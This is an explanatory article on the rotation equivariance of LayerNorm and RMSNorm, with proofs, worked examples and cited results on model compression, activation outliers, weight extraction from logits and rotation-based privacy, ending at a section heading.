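# Rotation equivariance of LayerNorm and RMSNorm, and whether normalization gives a transformer a privileged basis

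## What are LayerNorm, RMSNorm and a privileged basis?

Layer normalization (LayerNorm) and root mean square normalization (RMSNorm) rescale the vectors inside a neural network to keep their size within a steady range. Almost every large language model uses one or the other. These models are transformers, which represent each token (a word or a fragment of one) as a vector, a long list of numbers, and revise it layer by layer. Each number in the list is a coordinate, which may have a role of its own or may be arbitrary. A network has a privileged basis if its design or training makes the coordinate axes special. Normalization is relevant to whether a transformer has one because only some of the steps in normalization treat all directions in the space alike.

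### The stream and the blocks

A GPT-type language model first turns each token into a vector of d numbers, its embedding. The vectors then pass through alternating attention blocks, which move information between token positions, and MLP blocks, small two-layer networks that process each position separately. Each block adds its output to the vector it started from, so the vector at any depth is the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier blocks. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself. A block reads from the stream by multiplying it by a weight matrix, and writes to it by multiplying its result by another matrix and adding the product to the stream. After the last block, a matrix called the unembedding converts the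 stream into scores for the next token.

Normalization comes just before each read. With x for the stream at one position, a layer of the now usual "pre-norm" design computes

u = x + Attention(Norm(x))

x′ = u + MLP(Norm(u))

and the model normalizes once more before the unembedding. The original transformer of 2017 had the other order, Norm(x + f(x)), now known as post-norm. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, proved that in a post-norm network at initialization the expected gradients near the output are large, which makes early training unstable unless the learning rate starts very low and climbs. Without that warm-up, their post-norm translation model reached a BLEU score (a measure of translation quality) of only 8.45, against about 34 with it. Pre-norm models trained well without any warm-up.

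In a pre-norm model, normalization acts only on the copy of the residual stream that a block takes as input, so the stream itself stays a plain sum. A post-norm model instead normalizes the stream itself repeatedly.

### Four steps

For a vector x with d coordinates, LayerNorm first computes their mean and standard deviation,

μ = (1/d) Σ xᵢ  and  σ = √( (1/d) Σ (xᵢ − μ)² ),

and then outputs

LayerNorm(x)ᵢ = γᵢ · (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + βᵢ.

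RMSNorm leaves out the mean:

RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = γᵢ · xᵢ / √( (1/d) Σ xⱼ² + ε ).

The constant ε, typically about 10⁻⁶, only prevents division by zero. The gain γ and the bias β are learned vectors that have one entry for each coordinate and are the same for every token.

| Step | Operation | LayerNorm | RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean subtraction | subtract μ from every coordinate | yes | no |
| Division by a scale | divide the whole vector by one number | standard deviation | root mean square |
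| Gain | multiply coordinate i by γᵢ | yes | yes |
| Bias | add βᵢ to coordinate i | yes | usually not |

For x = (3, 1, −1, 1), with gains of 1 and no bias, LayerNorm subtracts the mean, 1, to get (2, 0, −2, 0), then divides by the standard deviation, √2, to get about (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0). RMSNorm divides x by its root mean square, √3, to get about (1.73, 0.58, −0.58, 0.58). Both shorten x to length 2, which is √d for d = 4, but only LayerNorm changes its direction.

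*Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) introduced LayerNorm as a substitute for batch normalization, which computes its mean and variance over a batch of training examples. Batch normalization was awkward for recurrent networks because sequences differ in length, so LayerNorm computes both statistics across the units of a layer on a single example. In *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, Zhang and Sennrich (2019) conjectured that LayerNorm succeeds because of its rescaling and doesn't need the recentring. Their RMSNorm, which only rescales, matched LayerNorm's quality on a range of tasks while reducing running time by 7% to 64%. On one translation model, a thousand training steps took 501 seconds with RMSNorm and 665 with LayerNorm, and the BLEU scores were 22.4 and 22.6 respectively. The two layers give identical results when the coordinates of a vector average zero.

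According to *Bug or Feature²* (2026), most open-weight language models released after 2023 use RMSNorm, including Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek, while many vision models keep LayerNorm. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) specifies RMSNorm with pre-normalization, and *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026) lists RMSNorm for the Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 models it covers. Llama 2 and Llama 3 also use RMSNorm, but GPT-2, GPT-J and the Pythia models, which are used in much interpretability research, have LayerNorm (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024, *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*).

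Some models depart from the standard design. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) compared the reference code of several open models with Llama's and found that OLMo 2 normalizes each block's output instead of its input. Qwen3 adds a normalization of the queries and keys, the vectors that determine the attention weights, but it acts inside the attention block, not on the stream. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the stream is several times wider, an n × d array from which each layer draws a d-dimensional input.

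### Folding

The gain and the scale both multiply, and it is easy to run them together. The gain differs from coordinate to coordinate but is the same for every token. The scale is a single number for the whole vector, and it changes with every token. Because the gain is fixed, the weight matrix W that comes next can absorb it, and the bias along with it. If z is the vector after the division, then

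W(γ ⊙ z + β) = (W diag(γ)) z + Wβ,

where ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate and diag(γ) is the matrix with the gains on its diagonal. An analyst can compute W diag(γ) and Wβ once, put them in place of the old weights, and delete the gain and the bias. The network then computes exactly what it did before. This is folding. Elhage and colleagues, in their 2021 framework, point out that mean subtraction folds too, since it is also a fixed linear map. Only the division does not, because its denominator depends on the vector at hand. (Batch normalization folds entirely: once training is over, its mean and variance are constants.)

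Folding preserves the function that a trained network computes, but a network trained in the folded form would not necessarily have reached the same solution. Ba and colleagues made the general point in 2016 that learning can behave very differently under two parameterizations of the same function.

### What makes a basis privileged

Suppose a block reads the stream through a matrix W, so it receives Wx (ignoring normalization). We can rotate the stream by replacing x with Qx everywhere, where Q is an orthogonal matrix (QᵀQ = I). Such a matrix preserves lengths and angles, and "rotation" here also covers reflections. If we replace W with WQᵀ, the block still receives WQᵀQx = Wx. If we do the same for every matrix that reads from the stream, and multiply every matrix that writes to it by Q, the new model gives the same outputs as the old one on every input, although each coordinate of its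 stream is now a mixture of all the old coordinates. The model's behaviour therefore doesn't depend on the choice of axes for the stream. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, give the same argument for word embeddings with any invertible matrix M, which the following weights undo with M⁻¹. If a layer divides by the length of the vector, rotations still work because they preserve length, but an M that stretches or skews does not, because it changes lengths in a way that depends on the vector.

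The argument fails for an elementwise function such as ReLU, a common activation function in MLP blocks that sets each negative coordinate to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Applying ReLU to (1, −1) gives (1, 0), and rotating that by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71). Rotating (1, −1) first gives about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. The results differ, and changing the neighbouring matrices cannot correct this in general, because ReLU has no weights to adjust and always acts along the same coordinate axes.

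This makes features more likely to line up with those axes. In this literature, a feature is a property of the input, such as the text being in French, that the network represents as a direction. If a feature lies along one axis, ReLU can pass or block it separately from other features, but if it is spread over many axes, ReLU distorts it along with whatever else those coordinates carry. However, Elhage and colleagues stress in the 2022 paper that features often fail to align even where the basis is privileged.

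In the 2021 framework, a basis is privileged when some aspect of the *architecture* encourages features to align with it. By this definition, Elhage and colleagues say that MLP activations and attention patterns have a privileged basis, while the residual stream, queries, keys and values do not. They set LayerNorm aside when judging the residual stream, because all of it except a variable scaling can be merged into adjacent weights. The broader usage, which also counts axes that *training* has made special, is more useful here because the training procedure may depend on the choice of basis even when rotating the basis leaves the network's function unchanged.

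### Equivariance and invariance

The exact condition on a function f is rotation equivariance, which means that f(Qx) = Qf(x) for every orthogonal Q, so rotating the input rotates the output in the same way. Invariance means that f(Qx) = f(x), so rotating the input doesn't change the output. A vector's length is invariant, so dividing a vector by its length is equivariant. ReLU is neither invariant nor equivariant. Multiplication by a fixed matrix is not equivariant in general either, but the weights can absorb the rotation, so it doesn't affect the argument above.

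Normalization should be equivariant to rotation rather than invariant, because a rotation-invariant layer would erase the vector's direction, and with it most of the information in the residual stream. The invariance described in the papers that introduced LayerNorm and RMSNorm is invariance to rescaling, which is unrelated to rotation. Zhang and Sennrich show that multiplying RMSNorm's input by a positive constant leaves its output unchanged, and the same is true of LayerNorm.

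### Kurtosis, and the puzzle

To find out whether a trained model has a privileged basis one needs something to measure. A widely used quantity is kurtosis, which records how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For the d coordinates of one vector it is

κ = (1/d) Σ (xᵢ − μ)⁴ / σ⁴.

A Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and some authors subtract the 3 and report "excess kurtosis". Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) argue in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that a stream without a privileged basis should also have a kurtosis of about 3. If no axes are special, each feature should point in a random direction. The standard way to draw a random direction is to sample d independent Gaussian numbers and rescale the vector to length 1, so its coordinates look like a Gaussian sample, up to a common factor that doesn't affect κ. The stream is a weighted sum of such directions,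 and a sum of independent Gaussians is also Gaussian. In practice, one averages κ over many tokens.

Kurtosis is very sensitive to a few large values. If one of 4,096 coordinates drawn from a standard Gaussian is set to 20, κ rises from 3 to about 35. A kurtosis near 3 is less conclusive than a high one. Elhage and colleagues concede in the 2023 paper that it does not rule out a privileged basis, because features that lie exactly along the axes would also give 3 if their values were Gaussian. They think this is unlikely because they expect most features to be absent from most inputs.

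Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers, certain coordinates of the residual stream hold values up to 20 times larger than those in any other coordinate. These outliers are hard to reconcile with the rotation argument, which treats the axes as arbitrary. If the axes were arbitrary, a large feature should be spread across the stream, contributing about 1/√d of its size to a typical coordinate, or 1/64 when d is 4,096.

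Normalization is the obvious candidate for giving a pre-norm transformer's residual stream a privileged basis, though the case for it is weaker than it looks. Every other operation that reads from or writes to the stream is a matrix multiplication or an addition, and Elhage and colleagues name LayerNorm as the one notable operation in the forward pass (the computation from input to output) that depends on the basis. Its mean subtraction singles out the direction (1, 1, ..., 1), and its gain acts on each coordinate separately, much as ReLU does. RMSNorm drops the mean subtraction but usually keeps the gain, so current models that use it usually still have a basis-dependent step. However, both steps can be folded into the next weight matrix, and when Elhage and colleagues trained a model with neither of them, the outliers were still there.

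## Why does dividing by a vector's norm favour no axis?

Once an analyst has folded away the gain, the bias and the mean subtraction, the only part of normalization left is the division by a scale. For RMSNorm this is the function

r(x) = x / √( ‖x‖²/d + ε ),

where ‖x‖ = √(Σ xᵢ²) is the length, or Euclidean norm, of x. The formula adds up the squares of individual coordinates, so it looks as if it depends on the axes. But that sum is the squared length of the vector, which comes out the same in any rotated set of axes.

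### The proof

Let Q be any orthogonal matrix. The squared length of Qx is

‖Qx‖² = (Qx)ᵀ(Qx) = xᵀQᵀQx = xᵀx = ‖x‖²,

so x and Qx have the same denominator. Therefore

r(Qx) = Qx / √( ‖Qx‖²/d + ε ) = Q ( x / √( ‖x‖²/d + ε ) ) = Q r(x),

which is rotation equivariance. The middle step holds because multiplying by a matrix and dividing by a single number give the same result in either order. The constant ε does no harm, since the denominator is still a function of length alone. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, extend their version of the proof to cover ε for this reason. Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy from Symmetry*, prove the same for an RMSNorm with one learned gain that multiplies the whole vector. Separate gains for separate coordinates are another matter.

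Suppose x = (3, 4) and ε = 0. The length of x is 5 and d is 2, so its root mean square is 5/√2 and r(x) = √2·(0.6, 0.8). A 90° rotation sends (a, b) to (−b, a), so rotating this output gives √2·(−0.8, 0.6). Rotating x first gives (−4, 3), which also has length 5, so it normalizes to the same vector.

A rotation by 90° is an easy test, though, because it only swaps the two coordinates and flips a sign. The elementwise function tanh also gives the same result whether it is applied before or after that rotation. A rotation by 45° mixes the coordinates. It sends (3, 4) to about (−0.71, 4.95), which normalizes to (−0.2, 1.4). Normalizing first gives √2·(0.6, 0.8), and rotating that by 45° gives the same result. With tanh, the order now matters, since rotating after tanh gives about (0, 1.41) and rotating before it gives about (−0.61, 1.00).

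Whether the division favours an axis depends on the norm. Suppose a layer divided by the sum of the coordinates' absolute values. That sum is 2 for (1, 1), but rotating the vector by 45° gives (0, √2), for which the sum is about 1.41. The layer would therefore favour the axes, because it would shrink a vector less when it points along an axis than when it points between them.

The only thing a rotation-equivariant layer can do to a single vector is rescale it by a function of its Euclidean length. Let f be any equivariant function, and let Q be the orthogonal matrix that keeps x fixed and reverses every direction perpendicular to it. Then f(x) = f(Qx) = Qf(x), so Q also keeps f(x) fixed. Q fixes only multiples of x, so f(x) = c(x)·x for some number c(x). Some rotation carries x to any other vector of the same length, so by equivariance, c depends only on length.

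*Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) describes RMSNorm, before its gain is applied, as projecting each vector along its own direction onto the sphere of radius √d. (If ε is above zero, the result lies slightly inside the sphere.) A sphere is the same in every direction, so it favours no axis. Unequal gains stretch it into an ellipsoid aligned with the coordinate axes.

### A numerical check

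Bouquet, Khodamoradi and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison numerically for six kinds of normalization in *KroQuant*. They drew a batch of 32 random vectors with 64 coordinates each and a random 64 × 64 orthogonal matrix. For each normalization, they rotated the vectors with the matrix, normalized them, and rotated them back. They then recorded the largest difference in any coordinate between these vectors and the ones normalized without rotation.

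| Normalization | Largest difference |
|---|---|
| RMSNorm | 0.0000017 |
| LayerNorm | 0.92 |
| BatchNorm | 1.3 |
| GroupNorm | 2.1 |
| AdaLN | 4.2 |
| AdaRMSNorm | 4.4 |

The figure for RMSNorm is rounding error. The others are large enough to be real failures, because a normalized coordinate is typically about 1 in size. BatchNorm computes separate statistics for each coordinate, and GroupNorm for each group of coordinates, so both depend on the choice of axes. AdaLN and AdaRMSNorm, which image-generating diffusion models use, scale each coordinate by an amount that depends on a second input. AdaRMSNorm divides by the same quantity as RMSNorm, so its failure comes entirely from this scaling. The RMSNorm in the test must have had equal gains, as a newly initialized one does, or it would have failed too.

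LayerNorm's 0.92 overstates how far it is from equivariance, because it is the worst of 2,048 entries. Before its gain is applied, LayerNorm differs from RMSNorm only in subtracting the mean, which removes one direction out of 64. The test is small and uses a single random seed, but this hardly matters, because one counterexample is enough to refute equivariance for LayerNorm and the result for RMSNorm is proved.

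Bouquet and colleagues asked this because they wanted to store a model's activations as 4-bit numbers, which works badly when a few coordinates are far larger than the rest. Mixing the coordinates with a suitable matrix spreads out the large values. In a language model with RMSNorm, engineers can build a rotation into the weights in advance, which adds no computation when the model runs. They can't do this in a diffusion model with AdaLN, so the mixing has to run at every layer of every step.

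### One rotation for the whole network

The equivariance of a single layer doesn't yet show that a whole model is indifferent to rotation. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove that it is, for any transformer whose normalization layers are RMSNorm without gains. They write every block in the form

z = W_out σ(W_in r(x) + b_in) + b_out.

For an attention block, W_in is the query, key and value matrices stacked together and σ is the attention operation. For an MLP block, σ is the activation function. In both cases the stream enters the block only through W_in and the result leaves only through W_out. Given an orthogonal Q, the theorem replaces the weights as follows. (Ashkboos and colleagues write vectors as rows, so their Q stands on the other side of each product.)

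| Weights | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of token t | eₜ | Qeₜ |
| Input matrix of each block | W_in | W_in Qᵀ |
| Output matrix of each block | W_out | QW_out |
| Output bias of each block | b_out | Qb_out |
| Unembedding | W_U | W_U Qᵀ |

The input biases and any bias on the unembedding stay as they are.

The new model computes the same function as the original. Its embedding puts Qx on the stream where the original model had x, and normalization turns this into Qr(x), by the proof above. The input matrix then gives W_in QᵀQr(x) = W_in r(x), as in the original model, so every attention pattern and neuron activation inside the block is unchanged. Where the block originally output z, its new output matrix and bias produce Qz, and the stream becomes Qx + Qz = Q(x + z). The next block therefore also starts from a rotated copy of the original stream, and the same argument applies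 to each later block. Finally, the unembedding computes W_U QᵀQr(x) = W_U r(x), so the scores for the next token are the same.

Ashkboos and colleagues wrote their proof for a post-norm network, which normalizes the sum x + z after each block. The argument also works for a pre-norm network, because applying Q before an addition or a division by the norm gives the same result as applying it afterwards.

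The addition also requires the embedding, all the blocks and the unembedding to share the same rotation Q. If the stream held Q₁x and a block wrote Q₂z, the sum Q₁x + Q₂z would in general not be a rotated copy of x + z, and no later matrix could separate the two parts to correct them. An orthogonal d × d matrix has d(d − 1)/2 free parameters, so a model with a stream of 4,096 coordinates belongs to a family with about 8.4 million dimensions, whose members all behave identically.

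Ashkboos and colleagues encountered this restriction when they tried to shrink models. Their method was to rotate the stream onto its principal components, the directions ordered by how much the stream varies along them, and then delete the least important ones. The principal components differed from block to block, so each block needed its own rotation Q_ℓ. To allow this, they inserted a matrix, Q_ℓQ_{ℓ−1}ᵀ in the notation used here, into the path that carries the stream past each block. It converts the old coordinates to the new ones before the addition. This adds a d × d multiplication at each block, because no neighbouring weight matrix can absorb it.

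Rotation alone doesn't change the model's output, so all the loss in performance comes from the deletion. With 25% slicing, Llama 2 70B kept 96% of its original performance on a set of standard tasks, or 99% after brief further training. When Ashkboos and colleagues instead deleted the columns with the smallest norms, without rotating first, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose into the thousands after only a few columns. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, and in practice the precision used to compute the rotations mattered. With a smaller calibration set, the 25% slice of Llama 2 70B had a perplexity of 4.89 when they computed the principal components in double precision, but 7.01 in single precision.

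LayerNorm models need an extra step because subtracting the mean is not rotation-equivariant. Ashkboos and colleagues fold the subtraction into the matrices that write to the residual stream, which leaves an RMSNorm model that the theorem covers.

### Lengths and angles, but no axes

Dividing by the norm favours no axis, but it does restrict how the stream can be transformed without changing what the network computes. In a network with no normalization, which is where Carlini and colleagues begin their proof, any invertible matrix S can transform the stream, not just a rotation, as long as the matrices that read from the stream undo it with S⁻¹. S may stretch the stream a thousandfold in one direction and shrink it in another.

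This stops working when the model divides by the vector's norm between the stream and the block. Suppose S doubles the first coordinate. It sends (3, 4) to (6, 4), which has length 7.21. Dividing by that length and then applying S⁻¹ gives (0.42, 0.55), where the original model had (0.6, 0.8). The result has the right direction but only 0.69 times the right length. For (4, 3) the factor is 0.59. Because the factor depends on the vector, no fixed matrix can correct it, whereas larger weights could correct a constant factor.

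The same reasoning shows exactly which matrices survive. Suppose some fixed matrix T recovers the original normalized vector from the transformed one, so that T(Sx/‖Sx‖) = x/‖x‖ for every nonzero x. Rearranged, this is

TSx = (‖Sx‖/‖x‖) x,

so TS sends every vector to a multiple of itself. Only a multiple of the identity matrix does that, so the ratio ‖Sx‖/‖x‖ must be the same number c for every x. S therefore preserves all lengths up to one overall factor, which makes it c times an orthogonal matrix. The factor itself is harmless, because RMSNorm's output doesn't change when the whole stream grows or shrinks (apart from ε, which one can rescale to match). The derivation does assume that the stream can point in any direction. If a model never used some directions, S could do as it liked there.

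Preserving lengths also preserves angles, because

x·y = ( ‖x + y‖² − ‖x‖² − ‖y‖² ) / 2

expresses the inner product of two vectors in terms of lengths alone. So normalization gives the stream a geometry that it would otherwise lack. Without it, whether two feature directions are perpendicular has no bearing on what the model computes, since a suitable S can make any two independent directions perpendicular without altering a single output. With it, the angle between them is a property that every rotated version of the model shares. But the geometry contains no axes. A d × d matrix has d² parameters, and these divide into d(d + 1)/2 for the choice of an inner product and d(d − 1)/2 for the choice of perpendicular axes within it. Division by the norm settles the first group and leaves the second entirely free.

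Elhage and colleagues overlooked this distinction in 2023 when they introduced the puzzle of the outlier coordinates. They wrote that one could transform the residual stream by "an arbitrary full-rank linear transformation", compensate in the other matrices, and get an identical function. Strictly, that is true only without normalization. Their argument still holds, because random rotations are enough to make the axes arbitrary, and later in the same paper they describe RMSNorm with a single gain as identical in any orthonormal basis.

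Attention heads in the same models do have the wider freedom. The score between two tokens is the inner product of a query and a key, and the standard design normalizes neither. Multiplying the queries by any invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose therefore leaves every score unchanged. The value and output matrices allow a similar change. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) counts one invertible matrix per head for each of these two changes, plus the freedom to reorder the heads. Rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, narrow the choice of matrix for queries and keys, as does the extra normalization of queries and keys in models such as Qwen3.

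Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, arrange these cases in a hierarchy. Linear layers allow any invertible matrix, RMSNorm allows any orthogonal one, and elementwise functions such as tanh allow only a reordering of the coordinates. They also point out that Q need not be square. A taller matrix with perpendicular columns of length 1 also preserves lengths, so one can rewrite a model with a wider stream, and therefore more axes, without changing its outputs. The change in d alters the root mean square by a constant factor, which the weights can compensate for.

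If an RMSNorm layer keeps its gains instead of folding them into the next weight matrix, far fewer orthogonal changes of basis seem to be allowed. According to *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026), when the gains distinguish every pair of coordinates, the only orthogonal matrices allowed are those that reorder coordinates and flip signs.

### What a model's outputs reveal about its weights

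Carlini and colleagues studied these symmetries because they limit how much of a model an outsider can steal. In their setting, an attacker can send prompts to a commercial model and obtain its logits, the scores it assigns to every possible next token. The logits are Wg, where W is the unembedding matrix and g is the final normalized vector, which has h coordinates. Since h is far smaller than the vocabulary size, the logit vectors from many prompts lie in an h-dimensional subspace. The attacker can find this subspace, whose dimension is the model's width, and use it to recover W up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix.

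Carlini and colleagues used the attack to extract the unembedding matrices of OpenAI's ada and babbage models, up to multiplication by such a matrix, for less than $20. They also confirmed the models' widths of 1,024 and 2,048. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response.

They also proved that no attack of this kind can recover W exactly. For any orthogonal U, a second model with WUᵀ in place of W, and its other weights rotated to match, returns the same logits for every prompt, so no number of queries can distinguish the two. For LayerNorm, the proof uses only rotations that preserve the direction removed by mean subtraction, but there are still many of these.

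An attacker can, however, reach this limit by exploiting the normalization. The last layer places g on a sphere, up to a gain that can be merged into W. Because W is linear, the logits then lie on an ellipsoid, whose shape shows how much W stretches the sphere in each direction. Fitting the ellipsoid leaves only a rotation unknown, which reduces the number of missing parameters from h² to about h²/2, or from roughly 1.05 million to 524,000 for a model as wide as ada. The sphere can't be used to find that rotation, because rotating a sphere leaves it unchanged. For h = 1,024, the method needs 525,825 logit vectors, and its running time can grow as h⁶. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated it only on Pythia-14M, a very small model.

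Yukhimchuk and colleagues use the same symmetry to protect users' text. A user's own computer turns the text into embeddings, rotates them by a secret matrix, and sends them to a server that runs a correspondingly rotated model. To make this exact, they had to replace the per-coordinate gains with a single number. Without the rotation, an attacker on the server can look up each vector in the model's public embedding table and read off the token. In tests on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, the attacker's ten best guesses included the right token for over 35% of tokens without the rotation and at most 1.3% with it. Perplexity rose by 0.4% after fine-tuning.

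The server still has access to the length of every vector, the distances between vectors and the attention scores, because a rotation preserves them. Yukhimchuk and colleagues warn that these may reveal tokens. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only moderately, so an attacker can also try to work out the secret rotation by comparing the rotated weights with the public weights the user started from. Yukhimchuk and colleagues tried attacks of this type, which recovered tokens at close to the rate of random guessing.

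## What does subtracting the mean do to the all-ones direction?

Subtracting the mean removes whatever a vector has along the direction (1, 1, ..., 1) and leaves the rest of it alone. Write **1** for the vector of d ones. The mean of the coordinates of x is μ = **1**ᵀx/d, so subtracting it from every coordinate gives

x − μ**1** = x − **11**ᵀx/d = Mx,  where M = I − **11**ᵀ/d.

M is a projection that sends **1** to zero and leaves any vector whose coordinates sum to zero unchanged. These zero-sum vectors are exactly those perpendicular to **1**, because **1**ᵀx is the sum of the coordinates of x, and they form a subspace of d − 1 dimensions. Gupta and colleagues point out that the part removed, μ**1**, has length ‖x‖·|cos θ|, where θ is the angle between x and **1**. Subtracting the mean therefore removes very little of a vector that is nearly perpendicular to **1**.

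### A sphere with one dimension fewer

The standard deviation of the coordinates is ‖Mx‖/√d, which is the root mean square of Mx. Before its gain and bias, LayerNorm is therefore the gain-free RMSNorm r applied to the projected vector:

LayerNorm(x) = r(Mx).

LayerNorm's output has length √d, like RMSNorm's, but its coordinates also sum to zero, a result that Gupta and colleagues credit to Brody and colleagues (2023). So LayerNorm only reaches the slice of the sphere of radius √d that is perpendicular to **1**, while RMSNorm can reach the whole sphere. With three coordinates, the slice is a circle, and with two, it is the pair of points (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If a vector's coordinates are all equal, subtracting the mean gives the zero vector, and LayerNorm outputs zero.

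Two vectors that differ only by a multiple of **1** get the same output, so no later computation on that output can distinguish them. Gupta and colleagues contrast this with batch normalization, which subtracts a fixed number from each coordinate, so a learned bias can put it back. LayerNorm subtracts each vector's own mean, so one fixed bias can't restore them all. In a pre-norm model, LayerNorm removes the all-ones component only from the copy that each block reads. The residual stream may carry a large all-ones component through every layer, but no block can use it.

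LayerNorm is not rotation equivariant. For example, the vector (3, 4) has mean 3.5 and standard deviation 0.5, so LayerNorm maps it to (−1, 1), and rotating that 90° anticlockwise gives (−1, −1). Rotating first gives (−4, 3), which has mean −0.5 and standard deviation 3.5, so LayerNorm maps it to (−1, 1) instead. LayerNorm cannot output (−1, −1) because subtracting the mean makes the coordinates sum to zero.

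### The rotations that still commute

Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026), in *Output-Aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, trace LayerNorm's failure to be rotation-equivariant to the mean subtraction, which distinguishes the all-ones direction from the others. This suggests that LayerNorm should still be equivariant under rotations that leave that direction fixed, and one can prove that it is.

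Suppose an orthogonal matrix Q commutes with LayerNorm, so that LayerNorm(Qx) = Q LayerNorm(x) for every x. The left side is always a zero-sum vector, and LayerNorm(x) can point in any zero-sum direction, so Q must send every zero-sum vector to a zero-sum vector. The only vectors perpendicular to all zero-sum vectors are the multiples of **1**. Since Q preserves right angles, Q**1** must be one of these multiples. Q also preserves length, so Q**1** is either **1** or −**1**.

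Conversely, suppose Q**1** = ±**1**. Then Qᵀ**1** = ±**1** with the same sign, and

MQ = Q − **1**(Qᵀ**1**)ᵀ/d = Q − (Q**1**)**1**ᵀ/d = QM.

Therefore LayerNorm(Qx) = r(MQx) = r(QMx) = Q r(Mx), where the last step uses the equivariance of RMSNorm. So the rotations that commute with gain-free LayerNorm are exactly those that map the all-ones direction to itself or its negative.

Rotations that preserve **1** have nearly as many free parameters as rotations in general. A rotation of d coordinates has d(d − 1)/2 parameters, and preserving **1** removes only d − 1 of them. For a stream of 4,096 coordinates, that is 4,095 out of about 8.4 million.

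### Why one special direction is not a privileged basis

Mean subtraction singles out only the all-ones direction, while a basis for the residual stream needs d directions. LayerNorm without gains is equivariant to rotations of the other d − 1 dimensions, so it doesn't favor aligning features with any particular direction in that subspace.

Nor is the special direction a coordinate axis. It makes the same angle with all d axes, and when d is 4,096 that angle is 89.1°. One can even rotate the coordinate axes into complete mixtures without disturbing it. For d = 4, take the matrix Q with rows

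½(1, −1, 1, 1), ½(−1, 1, 1, 1), ½(1, 1, 1, −1) and ½(1, 1, −1, 1).

The rows of Q are perpendicular and have length 1, and each sums to 1, so Q**1** = **1** and Q commutes with LayerNorm. Q sends the first axis, (1, 0, 0, 0), to (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and spreads the other three axes just as evenly. LayerNorm therefore treats an axis the same way as an even mixture of all the axes, so it does not privilege the axes.

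In their hierarchy of symmetries, Theus and colleagues put LayerNorm in the same class as ReLU. That class allows little more than reordering coordinates and splitting one into several positive parts. It is too restrictive for gain-free LayerNorm because it excludes the matrix above, which has negative entries. This does not affect their method, which first rewrites LayerNorm as RMSNorm.

The all-ones direction is privileged because no block's output depends on it, so it is also a poor place to put a feature. Nor can it account for high kurtosis. The formula for κ first subtracts the mean of the coordinates, so adding a multiple of **1** to a vector leaves its kurtosis unchanged.

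### Turning LayerNorm into RMSNorm

Even the one special direction disappears if an analyst moves the projection M elsewhere in the network. M can't be folded into the next weight matrix as the gain can, because M acts before the division and the gain acts after it. For x = (3, 1, −1, 1), applying RMSNorm and then subtracting the mean gives about (1.15, 0, −1.15, 0), while LayerNorm gives about (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0). The two results have the same direction but different lengths, because RMSNorm divides by the length of x instead of the length of Mx. The ratio between those lengths varies from vector to vector, so no fixed matrix can correct the difference.

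M has to move the other way, into the matrices that write to the stream. The stream is a sum, and M is linear, so projecting the sum is the same as projecting each term:

M(e + z₁ + z₂ + ...) = Me + Mz₁ + Mz₂ + ...

Here e is the embedding and each z is the output of a block. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers*, set out the conversion for a pre-norm model, with the gains and biases of its LayerNorms already folded into the matrices that follow:

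1. Subtract the mean from every embedding vector, including any position embedding.
2. In every attention and MLP block, replace the output matrix W_out with MW_out and the output bias b_out with Mb_out.
3. Replace every LayerNorm with RMSNorm, including the last one before the unembedding.

The new stream holds Mx wherever the old one held x. Each RMSNorm therefore computes r(Mx), which is what LayerNorm computed from x, so every block receives the same input as before. For example, let e = (4, 1, 0, 3) and z = (−1, 0, −1, −2), whose sum is (3, 1, −1, 1). Their means are 2 and −1, so the centred versions are (2, −1, −2, 1) and (0, 1, 0, −1). These sum to (2, 0, −2, 0), which RMSNorm turns into (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0). LayerNorm gives the same output for the original sum.

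Ashkboos and colleagues need this extra step for LayerNorm models. The converted model allows every rotation of the stream, including rotations that move **1**. The stream still has no component along one direction, but that direction rotates with the stream.

Jiang and colleagues take the redundancy one step further. If the coordinates of a vector sum to zero, the last is minus the sum of the others, so one can drop it and store d − 1 numbers. Their "compressed" RMSNorm, CRMSNorm, divides by

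√( ( Σ xᵢ² + (Σ xᵢ)² )/d + ε ),

with both sums running over the d − 1 coordinates that remain. The second term is the square of the missing coordinate. It looks as though it depends on the axes, but that is only because dropping a coordinate skews the space. If one describes the zero-sum vectors with d − 1 perpendicular axes instead, the formula becomes ordinary RMSNorm up to a constant factor. A pre-norm LayerNorm model of width d is thus an RMSNorm model of width d − 1 with one coordinate too many.

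Jiang and colleagues wanted to make transformers faster, but the gain was small. In one vision transformer, LayerNorm took 12.6% of training time. After the change, RMSNorm took 9.27% of the original total and the extra centring took about 1%, for a net saving of 2.36%. In GPT-3 architectures of the "XL" size and above, normalization took less than 1% of inference time, so there was little to save. More usefully for the question of bases, they also converted a pretrained vision transformer, ViT-H/14, and its accuracy on the ImageNet validation set did not change.

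### What the conversion requires

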